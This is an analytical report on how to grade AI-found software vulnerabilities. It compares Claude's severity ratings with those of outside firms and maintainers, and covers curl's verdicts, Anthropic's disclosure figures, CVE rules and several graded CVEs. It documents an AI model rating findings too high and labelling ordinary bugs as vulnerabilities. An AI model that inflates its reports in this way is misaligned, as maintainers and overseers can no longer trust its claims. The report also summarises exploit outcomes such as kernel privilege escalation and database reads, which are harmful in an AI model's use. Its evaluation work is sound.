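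| Grader | Main advantage | Main gap | Reason to lean one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Has just searched the code | Lacks the project's own severity rules | High ratings make Anthropic's product look capable |
| Hired firm | Experience with flaws in many products | Knows the project less well than its maintainer does | Anthropic pays the firm, but careless approvals would damage its reputation |
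| Maintainer | Knows what the project promises and how people use it | Time, and sometimes knowledge of how attackers combine flaws | A low rating makes the work less urgent and the project look safer |

Anthropic says Claude does not have access to many of the project-specific rules when it rates a finding. The firms take these rules into account, and Anthropic says this is why the firms tend to give lower ratings.

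Agreement among Claude, the outside reviewer and the maintainer on a flaw's rating doesn't settle whether it crosses a trust boundary. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) describes a memory error in the smart-card software OpenSC that Claude, the firm Trail of Bits and the maintainer all rate low. The error occurs when OpenSC reads profile data, but the page doesn't specify who can supply that data. A grader would need to find out before deciding whether an attacker gains anything.

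Ratings can also change after publication. In June, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) listed Claude's rating of the Temporal flaw, which was critical, but no rating from a firm or the maintainer. Claude had found the flaw by reading code, and nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. By November, Anthropic's public list showed the flaw as low, without identifying who had lowered the rating. A grader who quotes a severity label should record who gave it and when.

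### What hired reviewers found in April and May

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 findings and given 89% of them the same severity rating as Claude. The two ratings were at most one level apart for 98% of the findings. If the pattern held, they wrote, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

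A separate Claude agent had filtered out reports that seemed minor, and Anthropic sent the contractors only the most severe of the remaining findings, so the 198 were not a random sample. Anthropic also doesn't mention hiding Claude's rating from the contractors. Someone who sees "critical" on a report may look for reasons to agree, so the 89% figure could overstate how often the contractors would have reached the same rating independently.

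The May figures were less favourable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. Most of the reviewers worked for the six firms, though Anthropic's own staff assessed a small number. They reached these results:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Findings | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
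| Valid, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Reviewers kept 69% of the findings at high or critical, excluding the invalid ones. This is still well below April's 89%, even though the May figure doesn't count a downgrade from critical to high against Claude. The most likely explanation is that April's small sample contained the clearest cases and the reviewers later reached more doubtful ones.

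Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to project nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities among the 6,202. This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. If reviewers had begun with the most convincing reports and only half of the rest held up, the total would be about 3,300, which is still large. Reviewers have checked only 1,094 of the projected 3,900, and the rest are an estimate.

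### What maintainers' ratings showed in September

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry contains only a date and a cryptographic hash of the details. Anthropic adds severity ratings after sending the report and names the project once the disclosure window closes.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck used the ledger to compare Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity doesn't say how many findings there were, but a gap of 40 points would be too large to attribute to chance even if there were only a hundred.

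The September result is closer to the May one than it looks. Maintainers upheld at most about 56% (51.3 ÷ 91.5) of Claude's high and critical ratings. That figure assumes Claude had also rated high or critical every finding that maintainers did. In May, the hired reviewers upheld 69% of Claude's high and critical ratings on valid findings.

Selection could have moved the September figures in either direction. A maintainer who considers a finding an ordinary bug may never publish an advisory, so many rejected findings have no maintainer rating. Leaving them out makes maintainers appear to agree with Claude more than they do. But serious flaws may take longer to fix and publish, which would leave too many minor ones in the early sample.

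VulnCheck benefits commercially from doubts about the severity ratings that AI companies publish for free, because it sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Its posts about Glasswing end with advertisements for that service. But Garrity worked from a public ledger that others can check, and Anthropic's May figures also show Claude rating vulnerabilities too high. KIberblick reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers find its ratings inflated.

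The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The ledger gives severity labels without the CVSS ratings behind them, as Garrity (2026) complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, so readers can't see what Claude and a maintainer disagreed about.

### The updated comparison with hired firms

On 2 November, Anthropic published a table comparing Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings.

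| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two ratings matched exactly in 88.0% of cases and were within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as in April. If the labels were assigned at random in the same proportions, the ratings would match exactly about 46% of the time.

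Most of that agreement comes from findings that both Claude and the firms rated high. The firms accepted only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. They rated 189 findings critical in total, so using their ratings instead of Claude's gives a much lower count of critical findings.

If critical and high are combined, the firms upheld 1,373 of Claude's 1,430 ratings, or 96%. This doesn't show that Claude improved from May's 69%, because the table covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting high and critical ones. If a firm lowers a finding from high to medium, Anthropic may leave it waiting, and the disagreement won't appear in the table until later. The row for medium findings fits this explanation. Firms raised 35 of those ratings and lowered only two, and the raised findings would have moved up the queue.

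Maintainers' ratings don't appear in the table, so it can't confirm or correct Garrity's comparison.

### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

Anthropic also publishes a true positive rate, the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirm as real. It stood at 94.2% on 2 November. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if somebody had already reported the bug. It also counts bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that programs don't normally reach.

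Anthropic relies on the firms' confirmations because it learns what a maintainer thinks only after sending the report. If it waited for maintainers, it would have no verdict on thousands of reviewed findings. Anthropic calls the number of true positives "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

The rule is reasonable for checking whether Claude invents bugs, and the 94.2% figure is good evidence that it rarely does among the findings that firms reviewed. But the figure doesn't measure how many findings cross a trust boundary. A memory error that only an administrator can trigger may count as a true positive, even though its boundary verdict would be "crosses none".

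### curl's two sets of findings

The developers of curl, the data-transfer tool whose maintainers refuse to use CVSS, have published their verdicts on two batches of Claude's findings. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent the developers a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, points out that only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. It called another "just a bug" and the other three false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. A reviewer who checked only the code might have accepted those three.

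Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. One project is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The report also described about twenty bugs, with hardly any false positives. But Mythos had not found everything. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, after a community search that followed the May finding.

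The second batch came from OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that ask Anthropic to scan them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found over 29,000 candidates but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

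| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the report had the issue backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

If the firms had reviewed these 45 findings and agreed with curl about which bugs were real, Anthropic's rule would have counted 41 (91%) as true positives. Only five of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities under curl's rules. Both percentages are correct, but someone judging how dangerous a model is needs the 11%.

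Claude's main mistake in this batch was to call too many findings vulnerabilities, not to exaggerate their severity, since it had rated 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks Claude was too eager to use that label. Here 80% turned out to be "just a bug", compared with about 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is because curl had begun to demand more before calling something a low-severity vulnerability.

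A partial count taken a few days earlier gave a confirmation rate more than twice that of Stenberg's full count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that curl had confirmed six of 34 published reports, or 24% of the 25 it had decided, and rejected 19, with nine still waiting. Curl may have decided the easy or important cases first, so a grader should wait for a complete batch where possible.

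### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The dashboard figures for 2 November seem to describe a single line of findings that gets shorter at each step.

| Stage | Findings | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude suspects a flaw |
| Reviewed by a firm | 6,376 | Somebody outside Anthropic has checked it |
| Valid | 6,009 | The firm considers the bug real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Includes 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly |
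| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer has released a fix |

Outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the findings reported to maintainers, less than a third of the 6,009 that firms had found valid. The other 3,225 reports, or 63%, went to maintainers without that review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. The 94.2% rate therefore doesn't apply to most of the reports that maintainers receive, and it isn't a reliable estimate for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed.

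New findings alone can't explain the rise in the true positive rate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and found 4,576 valid, a rate of 91.4%. By November, the number reviewed had grown by 1,368, but the number valid had grown by 1,433. Even if every newly reviewed finding was valid, at least 65 earlier rejections must have been reversed or dropped from the count. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic explains why three other totals fell but doesn't mention this change. Anyone using the rise as evidence that Claude has become more accurate would first need to know what happened to those rejections.

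VulnCheck also found the rise suspicious, but for a weaker reason. The ledger's duplicates had gone from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding the same bugs while Anthropic delayed. But Anthropic defines a ledger duplicate as a bug that matches another of its own findings. The increase therefore shows that Anthropic had counted many bugs twice, which is a good reason to distrust the larger totals, but it doesn't show that outsiders found the bugs first.

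VulnCheck's figure for repairs is also too low. It counts the 217 findings that the ledger marks as fixed, whereas Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported finding that Anthropic knows has a released patch. Those 629 are only 12% of the reported findings, which is weak evidence that the rest are worthless. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and that it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without an advisory.

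Patch counts, which Anthropic calls a more reliable measure, can also make findings look more dangerous than they are, because they include fixes for problems that cross no trust boundary. OSS Scanner found 41 real problems in curl, and the developers had dealt with 30 of them when Stenberg wrote. At most five of those 30 were vulnerabilities.

### How wording inflates a report

A severity rating can be wrong because the report exaggerates what the attacker can do. One bug bounty researcher published an account of doing this. The report described a real flaw in a desktop application, but the researcher later compared its wording with the facts and found several mismatches.

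| Wording in the report | What the researcher later admitted |
|---|---|
| "Remote code execution" | The attacker needed local access |
| "Zero-click" | The application had to be in a particular state |
| Four categories of weakness | The list made the flaw look more severe |
| "No claims in this report are speculative" | Several claims were |

Words like these can change the score given to the same bug. In the earlier CVSS example, a flaw that gave a stranger on the network full control of a program scored 9.8. The score would fall to 8.4 if the attacker needed local access, and to 7.8 if a user also had to do something first. A model or hurried analyst rating the flaw from the title alone could therefore call it Critical when it should be High.

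The researcher sent a more modest version while the programme was still reviewing the exaggerated report, but the programme closed it as having "no security impact". The researcher believes the overstated framing made the finding lose credibility. A grader can make the same mistake by marking a finding down for boastful writing. It is better to ignore the adjectives and write a new sentence stating who can attack, from where, and what they gain.

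The researcher then devised a 35-point scale for checking reports before submission. The original report scored 11, the corrected version 27, and a later report about another flaw 33. The researcher wrote and scored all three reports, and designed the scale around their own past mistakes. The example illustrates how exaggeration can enter a report, even a corrected one, but three reports about two flaws can't show how common exaggeration is or whether the scale predicts anything.

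### Whether maintainers rate too low

Maintainers may also lean towards low ratings. Stenberg describes curl's key maintainers as strained and overloaded by the flood of reports, and an overloaded team saves time whenever it decides a finding is just a bug. Companies may also worry about their reputation. In the Cursor dispute, the vendor rejected a report for a reason that didn't fit the facts.

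A new disclosure rule will give maintainers another reason to choose a lower severity rating. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would shorten its usual 90-day wait before making details public. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the wait for findings reported from 1 January 2027 will be 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, unless a patch comes first. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's severity rating if the two disagree, so choosing "medium" over "high" will usually give the maintainer 15 more days.

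That temptation is probably small, because a maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days anyway. It can't explain Garrity's September comparison, which covers findings from before the change. But anyone who repeats the comparison in 2027 should expect some ratings to cluster just below "high" and should not treat them all as honest disagreement with Claude.

Under-rating a flaw is also risky for curl. Since October, the developers have handled low and medium findings in public, so if they wrongly rate a serious flaw low, attackers can read about it before a fix exists and curl's users are exposed. Other people can read the public reports and object, and researchers who are unsure about a finding's severity can still submit it privately and let the team rate it. These arrangements make curl's ratings more trustworthy than those of a vendor who closes reports in private without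 giving a reason.

The maintainer's explanation is usually more useful than the label, because the grader can check it. For three of the findings in May, for example, curl's team pointed to limits stated in its documentation. When neither side gives a reason, the grader can't tell from the two labels which one is wrong.

### What blind double grading would add

A better comparison would begin with a random sample of all candidates, including those that Claude rated low and those that no firm has reviewed. Someone would remove Claude's severity rating and any promotional wording, but keep the technical evidence. Two graders would then judge each finding without seeing each other's answers, using the same version of the project's security policy. Each would record the attacker's starting point, the boundary verdict and the severity separately.

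The maintainer would rate the same stripped-down report. If both outside graders side with the maintainer, Claude probably rated the finding too high. If both side with Claude, the maintainer probably rated it too low. If they disagree with each other, the policy or the evidence is unclear, and counting the case against Claude or the maintainer would be unfair.

The second grader also provides a baseline for how often people disagree. CVSS users often contradict their own earlier ratings, so some disagreement is unavoidable. If Claude and a firm disagree on 12% of the findings, that is a sign that Claude is worse than a person if two careful people reviewing the same findings disagree on only 3%, but not if they also disagree on 12%.

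A company that has already paid for thousands of reviews could afford a study like this. A random sample of 400 findings would estimate a share near 50% to within about five percentage points, 95% of the time. Grading each finding twice would take 800 reviews, about an eighth as many as the firms had completed by November. The graders would have to examine the code themselves, because two people who read only Claude's report could agree on the same wrong answer if the report left out a necessary condition.

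## Reading public totals of AI-found vulnerabilities

People outside an AI company usually learn about its model's findings as a total. Some totals count CVE records, which follow public rules. Others count reports the company has sent or plans to send, under rules the company sets.

### What earns a CVE record

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as a set of conditions that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", which is close to the boundary test. Under the program's rules in force since 25 August 2026, CNAs should also leave out several things that the Linux kernel's developers exclude, such as physical attacks on a product that doesn't claim to resist them and ways around protections that are imperfect by nature.

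Other rules increase the count. A CNA that can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the issue under one name. This is sensible for a naming system, but it means that some records cover issues that may not be vulnerabilities. Insecure default settings should usually count as vulnerabilities, although a CNA may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. Both sides of the argument over Ray's missing login could cite the guidance on defaults.

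The rules also determine how many records a problem produces. Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate identifiers, so one attack that chains four flaws may add four to the count, as would four unrelated crashes. Products that share faulty code share one identifier, but a product that misuses a library function that can be used safely gets its own. The bug in the *ip* package therefore counts once if the library is at fault, and once for each program known to be vulnerable if the callers are at fault.

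A CVE count also misses a lot of useful work. CNAs may not assign identifiers to flaws that nobody will make public, and they shouldn't assign them for products that were never publicly available. If a model finds a hundred serious bugs in a program before its release and the developers fix them, the count doesn't change.

### When the maintainer disagrees

A maintainer can object to a CVE record but can't always prevent it. The CNA most directly responsible for the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

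When a CNA refuses to assign an identifier to a flaw that isn't public yet, the next step depends on its reason. If the CNA says that no vulnerability exists, the requester has to go through the dispute process. If it accepts the vulnerability but doesn't want to assign an identifier, another suitable CNA can assign one without a dispute.

Many small projects aren't CNAs, so they have no right of first refusal. A CNA that handles a report about such a project is encouraged, but not required, to try to notify the maintainer. CNAs of last resort, which cover products outside every other CNA's responsibility, may skip this step to save effort. A maintainer may therefore first learn of a record from a user.

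Minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, describe a case in which a vendor and another CNA disagreed about whether a flaw was a vulnerability, and the other CNA published the record. A reporter also escalated a case after curl's developers refused to assign an identifier. Stenberg, posting as bagder, wrote that they hadn't considered the flaw "CVE material because of the circumstances". Someone replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV!" AI companies have a similar incentive, since a list of identifiers makes a model look capable.

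Someone who objects to a published record can ask the CNA to change it. The CNA can reject the record, for example because no vulnerability exists or because it duplicates another record, or keep it with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The 2022 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* gave the CNA three business days to acknowledge an objection and five to decide, but a new version replaced it in July 2025.

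Few published CVE records are disputed or rejected. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, examined about 40,000 records labelled 2025. In early January 2026, 120 of them (0.3%) carried the disputed tag, and CNAs had rejected 85 after publication.

Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that disputing one may take so much effort that few people try. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The *ip* package's maintainer objected in public, and that record still has no "disputed" tag. Johansson (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, quotes a message about seven records for the network program dnsmasq and the telephony server Kamailio. None of the seven had the tag at that point, although someone in the thread had asked the database company VulDB to add it to the dnsmasq records. A missing tag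 is therefore weak evidence that the maintainer agrees with the record.

### What the 2026 increase shows

Lbath and colleagues used a copy of the whole CVE list from 31 October 2026, with 304,028 records published since 2018. They counted a record as AI-found if its credits, or a list published by an AI laboratory or vendor, named a system based on a language model or that system's operator. They counted a flaw as severe if its CVSS base score was at least 7. They used the issuer's score if there was one, otherwise CISA's, and otherwise the NVD's.

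| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records published, January–October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records naming an AI finder | 268, apparently for the full year | 2,290, January–October |
| Share of scored records that are High or Critical | 46% | 56%, July–October |
| Different finders credited, January–October | 3,987 | 10,326 |

Records naming an AI finder made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026. Even if all of these 2,290 records were additional, they would explain less than 5% of the increase of 50,111. Only 43% of the year's records name any finder, and few mention the tools used, so AI's real contribution is almost certainly larger, but the records alone are not enough to work out by how much.

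Some indirect evidence suggests that AI contributed to the rise. The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with at most 1.3 in any year between 2019 and 2025. They already had access to their code, so a new way of searching it is a plausible explanation. People who had never been credited before also received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025.

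Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) contributed two thirds of the increase. A change in how one of them assigns identifiers could noticeably change the total. But it couldn't explain the whole increase, which occurred in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers.

The increase in severity is harder to attribute to AI. Lbath and colleagues still find it when they compare the same issuers or the same types of flaw. But among the same issuers, the share of severe flaws was already rising, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, before it jumped to 57%. Records naming an AI finder also had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers.

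That could mean AI systems find flaws of ordinary severity, or that many of the other records also came from AI systems but don't credit them. Either way, it doesn't support a claim that AI-found flaws are unusually severe. Scoring may also have contributed, because CVSS version 4.0 moves some administrator-only flaws from Medium to High. Lbath and colleagues report no comparison that holds the CVSS version fixed.

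The clearest change is in reports of old bugs. Among records where the age of the code is known, finders reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July–October 2026 as in 2025. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of other records, so we can infer little about most software from this increase.

Attackers haven't visibly sped up. For flaws that entered CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days each year from 2022 to 2026. The additional flaws may still be harmful, since attackers may not be using AI at scale yet, or may be using it in ways the list doesn't capture.

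### A top grade with a thin margin

The same study grades AI systems on how independently they work and how often their results hold up. The highest correctness grade requires expert-level precision, with roughly nine in ten results correct, on code that experts and automated testers had examined for years. Claude Mythos Preview received this grade because reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings.

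Lbath and colleagues define a correct discovery as a real vulnerability, but Anthropic also counts real bugs outside a project's threat model as valid findings. Nobody has published how many of the 1,587 valid findings are such bugs. If just 11 are, no longer counting them as valid would bring the rate below 90%.

The 11% from curl's OSS Scanner batch would get the study's lowest grade, but one difficult project isn't enough to grade a model that searches hundreds.

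### Anthropic's April claims and examples

Carlini and colleagues announced in an April 2026 post that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser", and that Anthropic had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. More than 99% of the findings had no patch yet, so the post could describe only a few. Of these, the FreeBSD attack is the most serious when the conditions it needs are met, while the others vary more in severity.

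| Finding | Attacker's start | What Anthropic showed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, 27 years old | Can connect to the machine over the network | The attacker can crash it repeatedly |
| FFmpeg, 16 years old | Can supply a video that a program decodes | A crash; Anthropic says the flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit further |
| Unnamed virtual-machine software | Controls one virtual machine | Memory corruption on the host, which could easily lead to a crash; no working exploit |
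| Linux, remote flaws | Can send data over the network | No successful exploit after several thousand scans |
| Linux, local flaws | Has an ordinary account | Full control, in most cases by combining flaws |

The OpenBSD flaw crosses a trust boundary by default, because it lets a stranger stop someone else's server. Finding it was impressive, given OpenBSD's reputation for security. But Anthropic calls it the most critical flaw from about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Since the most critical flaw only stops a server, the published evidence doesn't show that the model could take control of an OpenBSD machine.

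FFmpeg is a library for processing video, so its flaw matters most in services that decode strangers' uploads. If a crash closes only the uploader's own session, the uploader gains nothing. The virtual-machine flaw lets a customer affect the host computer, and a crash there could stop other customers' machines. Anthropic withheld the product's name, so a grader can't check how the product separates customers.

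The Linux results show why any report of an "exploit" should state what access the attacker started with. The kernel's layered defences stopped the model when it attacked over the network. The local attacks are serious, especially on shared machines, but an attacker first needs an account or another flaw.

These examples strongly support the claim that the model finds old flaws that experts and automated testers missed. They also support the claim that it can build complete attacks on some operating systems. It is less certain that it can do so on "every" major operating system, because after describing its Linux results, Anthropic writes only that it has built exploits for flaws in "most other major operating systems".

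For browsers, the post's evidence is limited to short descriptions and cryptographic hashes. The model found the flaws and built the basic exploits alone, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make some of the exploits more damaging. One result was a web page that could write to a visitor's operating system kernel. It shows what a skilled team can do with the model, which matters for assessing danger, but it isn't evidence that the model could do the same alone.

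Anthropic projected from a small reviewed sample that there were thousands of severe flaws, and none of the public examples can establish that total. But the examples may understate what the model can do, because Anthropic says the exploits it could discuss were the simplest ones.

### Big Sleep, XBOW and curl

Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, had reported 87 flaws by October 2026, and developers had fixed 82 of them (94%), according to Lbath and colleagues.

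FFmpeg's maintainers, many of them volunteers, complained in 2025 of "CVE slop". One Big Sleep finding was in a decoder for the video format of a 1995 LucasArts game. The maintainers fixed it, but objected that a rich company was using AI to create work for people it didn't pay. Few users would miss the format, but a public record of a flaw puts pressure on a project regardless of how important the flaw is.

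Google's side can reasonably answer that an attacker chooses which file to send, so an obscure decoder can be as exposed as a popular one if the program selects it automatically. The age of the game is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the flaw. The grader should check whether programs that handle strangers' files include that decoder. The maintainers' complaint about who pays for the repair can be fair even if the flaw crosses a boundary.

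XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had sent 1,060 reports to companies through the bug bounty platform HackerOne by June 2025. The companies judged 72% of the 886 closed reports to be genuine. Their judgments are better evidence than XBOW's own, because the companies ran the affected systems and could check each report against their own rules. However, the companies had fixed only 130 of the 1,060 (12%), and XBOW's staff reviewed reports before sending them.

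The low share of fixes doesn't show that the other reports were wrong, since many were recent. Automated testers also had low fix rates before language models. Between 2019 and 2023, developers fixed within 90 days only 26% of the reports from syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel. Big Sleep's 94% and XBOW's 12% thus reflect how many reports developers received and how long they had to fix them, as well as the quality of the reports.

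XBOW's total isn't comparable to a CVE count either. A company that fixes a flaw in its own website may never publish it, so a valid report may not result in a CVE record.

curl's experience changed sharply within about a year. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, report that by mid-2025 only about 5% of submissions to curl's bounty programme were valid. About 20% were "AI slop", meaning fluent reports without a sound technical basis. The remaining 75% were therefore neither valid nor recognisable as slop, so it would be wrong to blame every bad report on AI.

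Stenberg announced the end of curl's bounty in January 2026, to stop rewarding poorly supported reports. By October he was describing many good ones, though mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. People can accurately quote the 2025 figures to dismiss AI reports, or his later account to support them. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the end of payments may also have discouraged careless reporters. Both changes happened in the same period, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

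### Volume and risk

At the CVE Program's July forum, several speakers warned against treating a growing count of vulnerabilities as growing danger. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to name flaws, that more organisations now report them, and that only a small fraction need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence added that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use.

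Later figures from Lbath and colleagues weaken Gamblin's point about wider participation, at least for 2026, because six established issuers produced most of the increase. They don't affect the main argument, since a larger catalogue can consist mostly of flaws that few attackers want. Gamblin's employer works on forecasting exploitation, so this emphasis suits its business, but the same distinction follows from the CVE rules.

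Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, pointed out that people still have to review and coordinate findings before the findings become records. A monthly count therefore partly measures how fast reviewers work. If reviewers clear a backlog in October, that month's total can jump even if discovery didn't increase.

More reports can still increase risk indirectly, because a team busy rejecting harmless findings may be late in fixing a serious one. In the forum's survey, some participants described receiving ten times as many reports as before, along with backlogs and exhausted staff. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about this problem, so their answers can't show how common it is. But they are a good reason to use the number of reports as a measure of workload, though it is a poor measure of what attackers gain.

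### Questions to ask of any total

Suppose a company announces that its model has found 1,200 vulnerabilities in open-source software. A reader could ask the questions below, and the company might give these answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as one finding? | One bug, after removing duplicates |
| How many targets did the model search, and how much did people help? | 400 projects; people chose the projects but not the files |
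| Who confirmed the findings, and how did they choose which to check? | An outside firm checked 300, chosen at random, and found 270 real bugs |
| How many are vulnerabilities under the projects' own policies? | 90 of the 300 |
| Where does the attacker start, and what does the attacker gain? | 24 cross a boundary by default, 40 only under stated conditions, and the record is unclear for 26 |
| Who rated the severity, and with which version of CVSS? | The maintainers, with version 4.0 |
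| How many have a working attack with normal protections on? | 6 |
| How many have the developers fixed, and how long have they had? | 45 of the 90, after three months |

The company could truthfully say that 90% of the checked findings were real, but only 8% (24 of 300) cross a boundary by default. Because the company chose its sample at random, the reader can estimate that about 96 of all 1,200 findings do so, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130. If the company had checked the most alarming 300 instead, the reader couldn't scale up the result and would know only that at least 24 of the 1,200 cross a boundary by default.

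## Ten published findings graded from start to finish

The ten flaws graded here come from Anthropic's public list of findings in open-source software. Developers have fixed all ten, and each has a CVE record. The flaws differ widely in who could exploit them. Anyone on the internet could exploit one, while another required altering a file that only an administrator should be able to change.

### A full grade for Ghost

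Ghost is software for publishing websites and newsletters. Its developers fixed CVE-2026-26980 in version 6.19.1 after Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, working with Claude, reported it.

The flaw is in Ghost's Content API, which supplies a site's published posts to other programs. Those programs need a key, but Corgea's *Ghost has a SQL injection in Content API* reproduces the advisory, which describes the key as "public by design", so needing it doesn't mean the attacker needs an account. The boundary is therefore between the posts a site publishes and everything else in its database.

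According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), attackers could read anything in that database without logging in. The description lists no special setting or user action as a requirement. The flaw crosses a boundary by default, because a stranger could read private data on an ordinary site.

GitHub's record gives a score of 9.4 and rates the damage to integrity as High, although the description mentions only reading. If reading were the only harm, the version 3.1 formula would give 7.5. The higher score is reasonable because the database holds keys for administering the site. Fidelis Security's *CVE-2026-26980* reports that attackers have used the flaw to change websites and add malicious code to them.

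### The ten grades

The table names who set each severity score, where that is clear. The scorer isn't always the organisation that issued the CVE record. HackerOne issued the Rocket.Chat record without a score, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-29198* (2026) shows, and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-29198* attributes the later score of 9.8 to NIST. For the Linux flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-43074* (2026) lists a score of 7.8 without naming who set it.

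Some flaws have several ratings. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-40528* lists three scores for the OpenSC flaw. The FreeRDP flaw scores 8.5 in VulnCheck's *FreeRDP RDP File Parser Remote Code Execution via CLI Options*, while Debian's *CVE-2026-64624* marks it "unimportant". Labels in the table such as "Amazon's record" identify the organization that issued the record, which may not have chosen the score.

| Finding | Attacker's start | Boundary at stake | Project's policy | Gain | Published severity | Verdict and reason |
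|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost, publishing software, CVE-2026-26980 | Can reach the website | Published posts and the rest of the database | The interface's key is public | Reads the whole database | 9.4 Critical, GitHub's record | Crosses by default: any visitor could do it |
| Rocket.Chat, messaging, CVE-2026-29198 | Can reach the server | Outsiders and account holders | Implied by the login | Takes over a user's account | 9.8 Critical, NIST | Only under stated conditions: an OAuth app is configured |
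| Firecracker, virtual machines, CVE-2026-5747 | Root inside a virtual machine | Virtual machine and host | Built to keep customers on one host apart | Crashes a process; may run code on the host | 8.7 High (version 4.0) or 7.5 High (version 3), Amazon's record | Only under stated conditions: an optional feature is on, with further preconditions |
| Linux kernel, CVE-2026-43074 | Ordinary local account | User and kernel | Ordinary users may not alter the kernel's memory | Full control of the machine | 7.8 High, scorer not named | Crosses by default: an ordinary user becomes root |
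| runc, container software, CVE-2026-41579 | Can get someone to run a malicious container image | Container image and host | Maintainers treat it as a low-severity vulnerability | Makes a few fixed changes to the host's files | 3.3 Low, maintainers | Only under stated conditions: Podman or containerd starts runc |
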